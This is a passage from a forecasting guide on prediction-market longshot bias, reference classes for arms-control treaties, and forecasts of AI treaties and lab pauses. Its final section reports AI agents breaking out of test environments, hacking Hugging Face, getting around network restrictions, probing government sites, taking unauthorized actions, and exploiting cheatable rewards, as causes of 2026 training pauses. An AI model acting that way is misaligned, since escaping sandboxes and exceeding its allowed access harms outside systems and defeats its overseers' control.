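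*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Contracts bought below 10 cents cost 1.17 cents on average and paid out about 0.94% of the time. The table shows the average return for buyers who held these contracts until the market resolved.

| Subject | Every contract counts equally | Every dollar counts equally |
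|---|---|---|
| All | −6.3% | −19.3% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |

Political contracts show a clear bias by either method. The gains in sports could be due to chance, and so could the 19.3% loss across all subjects. That overall loss became a 4.1% gain when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related contracts, such as those on the candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight. Counting related contracts separately raises the same problem as the ten questions about one treaty.

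Their data also cast doubt on two simple explanations of the bias. The 10% of accounts that had most favored long shots made 27%, by value, of the next month's purchases below 10 cents, but lost about the same share of their money as everyone else. So the bias doesn't seem to depend on a fixed group of risk lovers. If the bias arose only because sellers have to tie up money, losses should have been smaller in markets where sellers could use the same dollar as collateral for several mutually exclusive outcomes. They were no smaller, though the comparison involves different events.

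Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how the bias changes over time, using 353 million trades on both platforms. He fitted a line in log-odds from the price to the frequency of the event, the reverse of the direction Zhang and Maloney used for people's judgments. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. For Kalshi's political contracts more than a month from closing, the slope was 1.73. If the line passes through 50%, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a 2.2% chance. Sports contracts had almost the same slope more than a month out, but their slope was between 0.90 and 1.10 in the last two days. Political prices on Polymarket had an average slope of 1.45, so on the same assumption a 10-cent price corresponds to a 4% chance.

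Le left out all prices below 5 cents, so the same formula may not hold there. With a slope of 1.73, it would turn a price of 3 cents into a probability of 0.24% and 1 cent into 0.035%. The Polymarket returns suggest a much smaller correction. Political long shots there paid back 54% to 84% of their cost, which would put a 3-cent contract at 1.6% to 2.5%. Those returns mix short and long horizons, so they may understate the bias in long-horizon markets.

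Older data from Intrade, a now-closed market, support adjusting low prices sharply downward when the outcome is far off. Page and Clemen examined 1,787 contracts, mostly open for more than a month. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time overall and 10.9% of the time in politics, and the bias was stronger more than 100 days before the contract ended. Prices very close to zero looked accurate, but any overpricing there is necessarily small in percentage points. A 1-cent contract that wins 0.3% of the time is off by only 0.7 points, yet it costs more than three times what it is worth.

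Heavy trading doesn't remove the bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it in all five volume quintiles of their sample, and on Polymarket the most heavily traded quarter of long-shot entries had the largest loss, 28.7%. Bartlett (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* and found that people bet too much on YES in markets that mostly end in NO. This also matters for treaties and bans, where the unlikely outcome is usually YES.

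### Markets with no bias, or the opposite one

Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found no favourite–longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange known for its election contracts. Snowberg and Wolfers mention two studies that found none in betting on horse races in Hong Kong and Japan. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that researchers have found the reverse bias in American baseball and ice hockey betting, where long shots were too cheap.

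In Le's data, weather prices within two days of closing were too extreme, perhaps because traders overreact to the latest forecast. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that combining data from different horizons and price ranges can hide errors in opposite directions. A correction estimated from a whole platform may therefore be wrong for a particular contract.

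### Play money and prediction polls

In a prediction poll, such as those on Metaculus, people can lower a forecast from 3% to 1% without paying a fee or giving up two years of interest. This removes the main reason people leave market prices too high. But they gain little from the correction, since scoring rules barely reward precision near zero.

Play-money markets are somewhere in between. Traders lose no real interest, but if their balances are limited, a bet against a distant treaty still ties up points they could use on questions that end next week. Le suggests polls as a comparison for political markets and notes that a fair test would need the same questions and horizons. Until someone runs such a test, a poll at 1% and a market at 3% don't necessarily reflect different beliefs about the event, because the market price may include 2 cents that nobody finds worth correcting.

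### How far to discount a low price

The ranges below are rough readings of the Kalshi, Polymarket and Intrade results for political YES contracts. Nobody has tested them as a rule.

| Price | Closes within about a week | Closes in a month or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% to 8% | 2% to 5% |
| 3% | 1% to 2.5% | 0.3% to 2% |
| 1% | 0.4% to 1% | 1% or less |

A contract on an AI pause or treaty may run for years. If the platform pays no interest, even a trader certain of NO would rather own a bond when the price is below some threshold, so the reader should work out that threshold first. At 4% interest, it is 3.8 cents for a one-year contract, 7.5 cents for two years and 18 cents for five. A price below the threshold gives only a rough upper limit on the probability.

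High trading volume doesn't justify discounting a low price less, but low volume makes the price less reliable in both directions. In a thin market, the current offers to buy and sell are a better guide than the last trade, and a price that a few hundred dollars could move is too unreliable to use. The price of a sports contract needs little or no correction in its last two days.

If a contract on the company's ban cost 3 cents and had two years to run, the chance of a ban would probably be between 0.3% and 2%. The price would be good evidence against a 10% chance, but it wouldn't settle whether to spend the $200,000 on the redesign, because the redesign breaks even at 0.4%, which is within that range.

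## Building an estimate for a treaty, ban or pause

If there is no market, or its price leaves too wide a range of probabilities, a forecaster can build an estimate from the history of similar agreements and the steps that remain. Autonomous weapons are a good example because the talks are under way and their procedure is public. The question is whether a legally binding international agreement that prohibits or restricts autonomous weapons will be in force on 31 December 2031, according to the depositary's register. A stricter version also requires the United States and Russia to be parties. The probabilities for the steps below are illustrative judgments.

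### Where the talks stand

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year.

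About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The compromise of 21 November, reached after 13 years of talks, left open whether the rules would be binding and gave the parties until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord.

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports broad backing in the UN General Assembly, but in Geneva, Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Some observers therefore want a separate process outside the convention, as states used for the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. An estimate has to cover agreement both within the convention and outside it.

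### Choosing the reference class

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists 44 historical attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions. Twelve were domestic or religious laws, unwritten understandings or voluntary export rules. The other 32 were attempts at binding international rules, and 31 of them became law.

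A success rate of 97% is no use for forecasting. Scharre and Lamberth studied why states obey some rules and break others, so almost every entry is an agreement that exists. When they call an attempt a failure, they usually mean that states broke the rules, not that states never agreed on any. They judge that nine of the 31 failed, were short-lived or later collapsed. Grouping several treaties into one entry hides other failures. For example, the entry on nuclear tests includes the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force.

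The case studies in the version published by the think tank CNAS, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, include more failed attempts. In 1899 Russia proposed a ban on submarines, and the other delegates voted it down. States never ratified a 1909 declaration on naval warfare and never adopted the rules for air warfare that they negotiated in 1923. The list of 44 omits the 1909 declaration and the 1923 rules, and it combines the 1899 proposal with a 1922 submarine treaty that never took effect. If all four count as separate failures, the success rate for 1868 to 1945 falls from 10 in 11 to 10 in 14.

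Even this count includes only proposals that reached a conference. For the period since 1945, Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* provides a better starting point because its dataset covers proposed agreements, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that reached these stages. *Dual Use Deception* starts from modern weapons technologies instead of treaties, so its data can include weapons that nobody tried to restrict. A class that includes such weapons should have a still lower success rate, since Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control as the exception rather than the rule.

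In other forecasts of rare political events, the base rate also depends on which cases are counted. For their 1988 questions on nuclear proliferation, Tetlock and colleagues chose 21 countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one or could plausibly start one. Three of them openly became nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14%. If the researchers had included all 200 or so countries, the rate would have been 1.5%.

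| Reference class | Record | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Binding international rules listed by Scharre and Lamberth | 31 of 32 became law | 97% per attempt |
| Attempts from 1868 to 1945, with the additional failures | 10 of 14 became law | 71% per attempt |
| New weapons laws under the CCW | None in 30 years | At most about 10% a year |

The last row relies on a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), and its rate is the upper limit from the rule of three. This class is the best one for the CCW route because it has the same institution and consensus rule. Its rate also depends on what counts as a success. In 2003 the parties adopted a binding protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, which regulates what happens after a war rather than the weapons themselves. A forecaster who counts that protocol has one success in 30 years.

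The first two rows give the chance that an attempt ever succeeds, but the question has a deadline. To estimate the chance of success by that date, a forecaster also needs to know how long the attempts in the class took.

### Ozone, Asilomar and other famous precedents

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect in 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. The best-known precedent for a pause is the voluntary halt that a group of scientists called for in 1974 on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until the following year, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the halt with safety guidelines.

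These cases show that such restrictions are possible, but they are poor evidence of how often they happen, because people remember them for having worked. To estimate a rate, a forecaster would have to search for environmental treaties that stalled and calls for research moratoria that scientists ignored. The Asilomar case shows that a voluntary pause can start within months, since it needs no ratification. Such a pause can also end as quickly, so a question about one should state a minimum length.

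The forecaster then has to ask how her case differs from the rest of the reference class. Scharre and Lamberth think that arms control depends most on a weapon's military value, and also on how horrible people find it, whether states can draw a clear line and check compliance, and how many of them have to cooperate. Autonomous weapons look useful, autonomy comes in degrees, and inspectors would have trouble verifying what a weapon's software can do. These are reasons to give a ban on autonomous weapons a lower probability than a ban on, say, blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995.

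A general pause in AI development is less like these precedents. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds it harder to control on most of them. The same models and hardware serve civilian and military purposes, and leading in AI brings prestige instead of stigma. The comparison is one author's qualitative assessment, so it supports a lower estimate but does not show how much lower it should be.

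If the agreement must include inspections, the class shrinks again. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other areas of arms control since the Second World War. One of the two, on conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed.

### When it has never happened

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but a forecaster needs a best estimate. Laplace's rule of succession, the formula from the earlier coin-flipping example, puts the chance of an event in the next year, after *s* events in *n* years, at

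(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight years without an event, this is 1/10, or 10%. Jeffreys' prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, leads to

(s + ½) / (n + 1)

which is 5.6% for the same eight years.

Both formulas follow from Bayes's rule if the unknown yearly chance stays the same and the years are independent. They differ in the beliefs the forecaster starts with, before she sees any data. Laplace's rule treats every chance between 0 and 100% as equally likely. This is a natural way to express ignorance, but the answer depends on the scale she chooses, because treating all probabilities as equally likely is different from treating all log-odds as equally likely. Jeffreys found a method that gives equivalent starting beliefs on any scale. For a yes-or-no event, it puts extra weight on chances near 0 and 100%.

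Neither formula's starting point reflects what people know about treaties. With no data, both give a 50% chance of an event in the first year, a figure no diplomat would have given for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Comparable negotiations are a more reasonable starting point. If they seemed to produce a treaty about once in 50 years of talks, the forecaster could treat that as one success in 50 earlier years. After n years without a treaty, her estimate for the next year would be 1/(50 + n), so 13 such years would lower it only from 2% to 1.6%.

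The two standard formulas also can't produce very small probabilities from a short record. For something that has never happened in the United Nations' 81 years, Laplace's rule gives 1.2% for the next year and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.6%. Reaching 0.1% would take 998 years without the event under Laplace's rule, or 499 under Jeffreys' prior. A forecaster who gives 0.1% for a new kind of political event therefore needs a positive reason to think it is difficult, such as a country with a veto and a strong interest in using it.

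Experts draw on such reasons. By 1997, 52 years had passed without a nuclear attack. From that record, Laplace's rule would have given a 32% chance of an attack in the next 25 years, and Jeffreys' prior 18%. The nuclear experts in the study by Tetlock and colleagues said 11%. Across all forecasters, those who thought deterrence was robust gave lower probabilities than those who thought it was fragile, with a correlation of −0.68 for the 25-year forecasts.

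The CCW has produced no new weapons law in 30 years, which gives a 14% chance of one in the next five years under Laplace's rule and 7% under Jeffreys' prior. Counting only the 13 years since talks on autonomous weapons began raises these figures to 26% and 15%. The starting date matters about as much as the formula, and the longer record seems better because it includes the convention's other subjects. These figures are for adopting a law, and bringing it into force takes longer.

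### From five years to ten

With a constant hazard rate of *h* per year, the chance that an event happens within *T* years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

A 5% chance over five years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.02% a year. At that rate, the chance over ten years is 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), because each five-year period has a 95% chance of passing without the event. Over 25 years it is 22.6%. Adding the yearly chances is almost as accurate when the total is small. For a hazard rate of 1% a year, addition gives 5% over five years, and the correct figure is 4.9%. Over a century, however, addition gives 100%, while the correct figure is 63%.

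Tetlock and colleagues checked whether people scale their forecasts in this way. On the questions about nuclear status and borders, the ten-year forecasts were on average 4 percentage points higher than the five-year ones, and the 25-year forecasts were another 8 points higher. The researchers then used each person's five-year forecast to predict the longer-range forecasts that person gave. The compounding formula missed by 8 points on average, and simple addition missed by 10. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little. The nuclear experts came closest to the compounding formula.

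These results are of little use for estimating tail probabilities because the scale is coarse, and under the formula a five-year forecast of zero stays at zero however long the period. The researchers attribute the results to people anchoring on their first answer and adjusting too little. They also consider whether the hazard really changed over time, but don't think that fits the years from 1997 to 2022.

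The forecasters may also have been right to raise their forecasts less than the formula implies if they were unsure of the hazard rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 4% a year. The average rate, 2.1%, compounds to 41% over 25 years. But the low rate gives 5% over that period and the high rate gives 64%, so her forecast should be the average of those two probabilities, about 34%. This is below 41% because each year without the event makes the low rate more likely to be the right one.

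A crisis can suddenly change the chance of a treaty. If a treaty has a 1% chance in an ordinary year and a 30% chance in a year with a serious accident, and such accidents occur in 5% of years, the overall chance is 2.45% a year. More than half of that comes from the crisis years. A forecaster can use a long record of ordinary years to estimate the 1%, but it is almost no help in estimating the 30%. She has to estimate that separately, for example from what governments did after earlier disasters. If an accident then happens, she should raise her forecast to about 30% at once rather than gradually.

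Shocks differ in how long they affect the hazard rate. An accident that leads to a few hearings and then drops out of the news has little lasting effect. But if an accident leads one country to adopt a ban, and that ban makes it cheaper for its trading partners to do the same, the rate may keep rising long after the accident. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends that forecasters use simulated worlds to practise telling stable systems from unstable ones, in which one change causes further changes.

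Official calendars also make the rate uneven. The new mandate on autonomous weapons runs until 2028, so a binding text is much less likely in 2027 than at the 2028 review of the results. Spreading the probability evenly over five years would make the forecast for 2027 too high.

### Multiplying the stages

A treaty has to pass several stages, and multiplying their probabilities produces a small number. Five stages at 50% each give 3%, while five at 70% each give 17%, so a moderate disagreement about every stage becomes a more than fivefold disagreement about the result.

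Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. Forecasters who judge each stage separately tend to forget this, and their product is too low because the stages have common causes. For example, there may be a 50% chance that the major powers want a treaty. If they do, each of five stages has a 90% chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Judged separately, each stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is 30%, because the stages usually succeed or fail together.

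The error can be far greater for unlikely events. If there is a 10% chance that the powers want a treaty, and each of five stages has a 90% chance of success when they do and a 5% chance when they don't, each stage has a 13.5% chance overall. Multiplying the five overall chances gives 0.0045%, but the true chance is about 5.9%, because the stages share a common cause. A forecaster can avoid the error by estimating the chance of the common cause first, or by estimating each stage as if the earlier ones had just succeeded, taking into account what that would show about the governments involved.

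The product also covers only one route, and there are at least two for autonomous weapons. The probabilities in the table are conditional on the rows above them.

| Stage | Within the CCW | Separate treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The parties agree on a text by the end of 2028: 30% | Willing states open their own negotiations by early 2029: 25% |
| Adoption | The text is legally binding: 10% | They adopt a binding treaty: 50% |
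| Entry into force by the end of 2031 | 50% | 50% |
| Product | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The estimate for a binding text within the CCW is low because Russia and the United States oppose one, and either can block it. The estimates for entry into force are based on past delays. The blinding-laser protocol took nearly three years from adoption to entry into force, and the landmine treaty took 15 months from signature.

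Both routes are unlikely to succeed by 2031, so their probabilities add up to about 8%. This is close to the 7% to 14% from the CCW's record, although that range covers only one of the routes. If the stages had given 0.1%, the forecaster would have had to explain why this case was so much harder than the record suggests, or look for a route or common cause she had missed. Comparing the estimate with the record can also show that it is too high, since the earlier experiments on unpacking showed that listing routes separately can inflate an estimate.

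For the stricter version, a separate treaty adds little to the probability, because the United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out of it. A CCW protocol would bind only the states that accept it, and the United States did not join the 1995 ban on blinding lasers until 2009. If the chance that both countries join by the end of 2031 is 10%, the 1.5% falls to 0.15%. The company with the threatened product should therefore decide which version matters to it. If its main customer is the American military, a treaty without the United States may cost it very little.

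### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

An estimate of 0.15% depends on the assumptions that the stages are the right ones and that the judgments about them are reasonable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that such assumptions can matter more than the calculated number.

1. A calculated probability is the chance of the event given that the calculation and the reasoning behind it are sound.
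2. No argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed.
3. For very small probabilities, the chance of a flaw is often much larger than the calculated figure.
4. If the argument is flawed, the event is probably more likely than the calculation says, because there is so little room below a tiny number.

It follows that the overall probability is usually higher than the calculated one. With X for the event and A for a sound argument, the formula is

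P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If a model's estimate of an event's probability is 0.01%, but the model has a 2% chance of being wrong and the event would have a 5% chance in that case, the total probability is 0.0098% + 0.1%, or about 0.11%. That is 11 times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report's estimate is one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the event would have a one in a thousand chance in that case, the total is just over one in a million.

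"Probing the Improbable" divides the chance of a flaw in an argument into three parts: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may misapply it, or the calculation may be wrong. The paper then looks for error rates in comparable work. A statistical analysis of medical journals suggested that they would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received the scrutiny given to the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of administrations. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Most such errors are harmless, so these rates give only a rough idea of how often a conclusion is wrong. For a treaty forecast, faulty arithmetic is probably a smaller danger than overlooking a route to the treaty or misjudging a government.

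The argument is most persuasive when the calculated number is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Even if the chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind that figure were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹⁵. The collider may well be safe, but a reasonable person can't put the chance of disaster as low as 10⁻⁴⁰.

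One objection is that doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that it can in general. But an estimate of 0.01% can fall by at most 0.01 percentage points and rise by nearly 100. The same reasoning lowers estimates very close to 100%.

A more serious objection is that the method would inflate every tiny probability. Take a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets, each with a 0.01% chance of winning. If a forecaster applied the 2% and 5% from the earlier example to every ticket, each would get about 0.11%, and the chances would add up to 1,098%. The 5% is the wrong figure here. Even if the reasoning about the lottery is wrong, perhaps because someone has rigged the draw, an arbitrary ticket still has an average chance of 0.01%, so the estimate should stay at 0.01%.

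The fallback probability therefore has to be what the forecaster would believe without the argument, not a standard allowance for doubt. For a treaty, that is the rate in a suitable reference class. For an invented catastrophe with no evidence behind it, the fallback may be as tiny as the original number. This also helps with the earlier worry that anyone could veto a technology by imagining a large enough disaster, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses as "Pascal's mugging". The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny, but that doesn't resolve the worry for risks whose probabilities are tiny.

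The correction applies to calculated numbers, such as the output of a model or a product of stages. A forecaster who says "0.1%, all things considered" may already have allowed for her own mistakes, so adding another allowance could count the same doubt twice. Range compression may also have raised her answer further.

Independent arguments can reduce the correction. If two of them give the same low figure and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04%. With a fallback estimate of 5%, the possibility of error then adds 0.002 percentage points to the estimate instead of 0.1. Two calculations that rely on the same assumption about Russia are not independent.

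The 0.15% for a treaty that binds both the United States and Russia comes from one line of reasoning. A forecaster might think there is a 10% chance that this reasoning is badly wrong, for example because an atrocity committed with autonomous weapons could change both governments' minds. If she would put the chance of a treaty at 3% in that case, her estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 0.4%. More than two-thirds of that estimate comes from the possibility that her reasoning is wrong, so she would learn more by studying how the two governments reacted to past atrocities than by refining the probability of each stage.

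## Estimates of AI treaties, bans and pauses, and what happened

Half a dozen platforms carry forecasts of what governments and companies will do about AI, but their deadlines and definitions differ. Some deadlines have now passed, and several events that forecasters had thought unlikely happened in the summer of 2026.

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gives October 2025 forecasts for a treaty between the United States and China. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a play-money market, concerns a much more demanding outcome. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers government limits on individual AI systems, using the ninth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Orrery's *The market moved* gives a July 2026 Polymarket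 price for US government action against Anthropic, a leading AI company.

Other questions are about restraint by the companies themselves. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) required a halt to every training run above some size. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) was about a shared promise. Under the rules of Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, a pause in training any model counts. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* give Kalshi's price in early June 2026. The most recent figure is in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

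| What has to happen | Deadline | Source | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China both sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 2030 | Metaculus | Oct 2025 | 26% |
| The US and China are both party to such a treaty | 2030 | Metaculus | Oct 2024 | 20% |
| The same | 2030 | Metaculus | Oct 2025 | 16% |
| Major powers adopt and enforce a moratorium on frontier AGI development | End of 2033 | Manifold | Mar 2026 | 23% |
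| The US, UK or EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 2030 | Forecasting Research | May–June 2026 | 50% |
| The US government removes public access to another Anthropic model | End of 2026 | Orrery | July 2026 | 31% |
| Three or more leading labs jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities | Before 2026 | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | 0.5% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause of all training runs above a certain size, for safety | Before 2026 | Metaculus | Before Oct 2025 | 2.5% |
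| The same | Before 2026 | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | 0.1% |
| xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses any model's training, or any AI research, for safety | Before 2027 | ClearMarket | 3 June 2026 | 10% |
| Anthropic pauses AI training | End of Oct 2026 | 24/7 Wall St. | 10 Oct 2026 | 40% |

### Signing a treaty, joining one and enforcing one

The forecast that the United States and China would both be party to a treaty by 2030 fell from 20% to 16% in a year, mostly because less time remained. Metaculus resolved the 2025 part of the question on 1 January 2025, so "2030" seems to mean 1 January 2030, and the time left shrank from about 5.2 years to 4.2. At a constant hazard rate, this would lower the forecast from 20% to 16.5%. Over the same year the forecast for signing fell from 35% to 26%. The shorter time would have lowered it only to 29%, so forecasters did become somewhat more doubtful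 about a signature. At a constant hazard rate, the 16% forecast would fall to about 12% in December 2026.

The gap between 26% for signing and 16% for joining is the table's clearest measure of the effect of wording, because both questions have the same platform, month and deadline, though few people answered them. Together the forecasts imply that if both countries sign by 2030, there is a 62% chance that both will have joined by then. That looks high, given that both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and neither has ratified it. An American president can join some agreements without a Senate vote, which would be faster. But if the chance of joining after a signature were 30%, the forecast for joining would be 8%, half the Metaculus figure.

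Manifold's question resolves Yes only if governments halt the training of frontier AI above some threshold, or cap computing power to prevent AGI, and enforce the rule by means such as inspections, chip controls or sanctions. The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all adopt the moratorium, or a smaller coalition must adopt it and commit to enforcing it against everyone else. A treaty that only monitors AI does not count, nor does a ban on autonomous weapons alone, and the question resolves No if enforcement is unclear.

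Nine traders had put the chance of an enforced halt by the end of 2033 at 23%, or about 3.3% a year. The 16% for a US–China treaty works out at 4.1% a year. It is odd for an enforced halt to be nearly as likely as a treaty that might only monitor AI development. Part of the explanation is that a coalition could enforce a halt without China's consent, but at least one of the two estimates is probably still far too high or too low. The 23% is more suspect because it came from only nine people trading with play money.

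### The pause that had to cover every large run

Metaculus' pause question would have resolved Yes if OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic had announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A play-money copy on Manifold, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, states that a pause of any length would count. The Metaculus forecast was 2.5% after 85 people had answered, and the Manifold copy stood at 4% in February 2025. By October 2025 the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 0.1%. None of the companies announced such a pause, and the question resolved No.

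The last forecast was the lowest that Metaculus accepts, and the approaching deadline explains only part of the drop. A 2.5% chance spread evenly over the question's 22 months would have left about 0.3% for the last 12 weeks, or more if the forecasters gave their 2.5% some months after the question opened. The forecasters had apparently become more confident that no lab would stop.

An earlier question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether any of the three companies would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. Metaculus also resolved this question No for all three.

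Results like these barely separate good forecasters from bad ones, because a No is only 1.02 times as likely at a probability of 0.1% as at 2.5%. A forecaster who gave 0.1% for the last 12 weeks of 2025 and expected the same rate to continue would have given about 0.3% for the next eight months, but OpenAI announced a pause in the eighth month.

### Three pauses in six weeks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI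 training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development because of safety concerns.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that most of this training had already resumed, so the pause was largely over when the public learned of it.

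OpenAI paused work on its newest models again in September, after an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. 吴 (2026) reported for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, that the pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the models that involved tools. KQED called it the company's second pause in three months, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the dates as 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, the company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

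Kalshi's contract opened on 19 December 2024, according to a saved copy in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. The price was 10% on 3 June 2026, after a day with $4 in trades, and 13% around 8 June. The criterion is a pause, for safety reasons, in "development or training on any model" or in any other AI research. On a plain reading, all three pauses meet it.

The criterion is so broad that 10% makes little sense as a forecast of the event as written. In January, a commenter on Kalshi's page had called the question weird because companies "routinely pause development" over safety concerns. Anthropic's August post partly supports this complaint. In April the company had frozen all changes to its production training environments for about a month to fix faults such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. A literal reader could call that a pause in development for safety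 reasons, in which case the event had already happened when traders priced it at 10%.

Traders were probably pricing only the chance of a pause public enough for Kalshi to pay out, so the price could be low even if some kind of safety pause was likely. In an invented example, traders see a 5% chance of an unmistakable public pause and a 60% chance of an ambiguous one that Kalshi would accept one time in twelve. The contract would be worth 10 cents, even though the chance of some kind of safety pause was 65%.

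The payout depends on what the accepted sources report as well as on what happens. Kalshi's short rules name only the New York Times, while the full rules also accept the companies' own releases and let Kalshi determine the payout if it can't establish the outcome. The law firm Steptoe describes another ambiguous contract on which Kalshi paid Yes holders 26 cents and No holders 74 cents. Forecasters should therefore be scored on whether a lab paused, regardless of what the contract paid.

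### How much one Yes is worth

Suppose one forecaster had given Kalshi's event a 30% chance in June and another had given it 10%. The first gave three times as much probability to the pause that happened, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour her by three to one. Someone who had trusted the second forecaster four times as much, perhaps because of his longer record, should still favour him by four to three. The result refutes neither forecast, since events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A year without a pause would have favoured the second forecaster by only nine to seven.

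The contract needs only one pause, and the three pauses had causes in common, so they don't raise the odds to 27 to one. Both companies were responding to AI agents that had broken into outside systems. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development. Some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of the letter, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

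Considering only the contract that produced a surprise would repeat the forecaster's dilemma, so the questions that resolved No should be counted too. Forecasters gave 1% to a US–China treaty by 2025, 2.5% to a pause of all large runs before 2026 and 10% to Kalshi's event. If these forecasts were right and the events were independent, there was a 13% chance that at least one would happen. One Yes is therefore mildly surprising, and weak evidence that forecasters neglect sudden changes in AI governance.

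The price is also a small test of the discount for long-dated political contracts, which would have cut 10% to between 2% and 5%. The pause was 3.3 times as likely under the raw price as under a corrected 3%, which is evidence for the raw price. The discount describes an average over many contracts, so one case can't overturn it. But the discount probably suits a contract with sharp criteria better than one whose wording covers things that companies do quietly every year.

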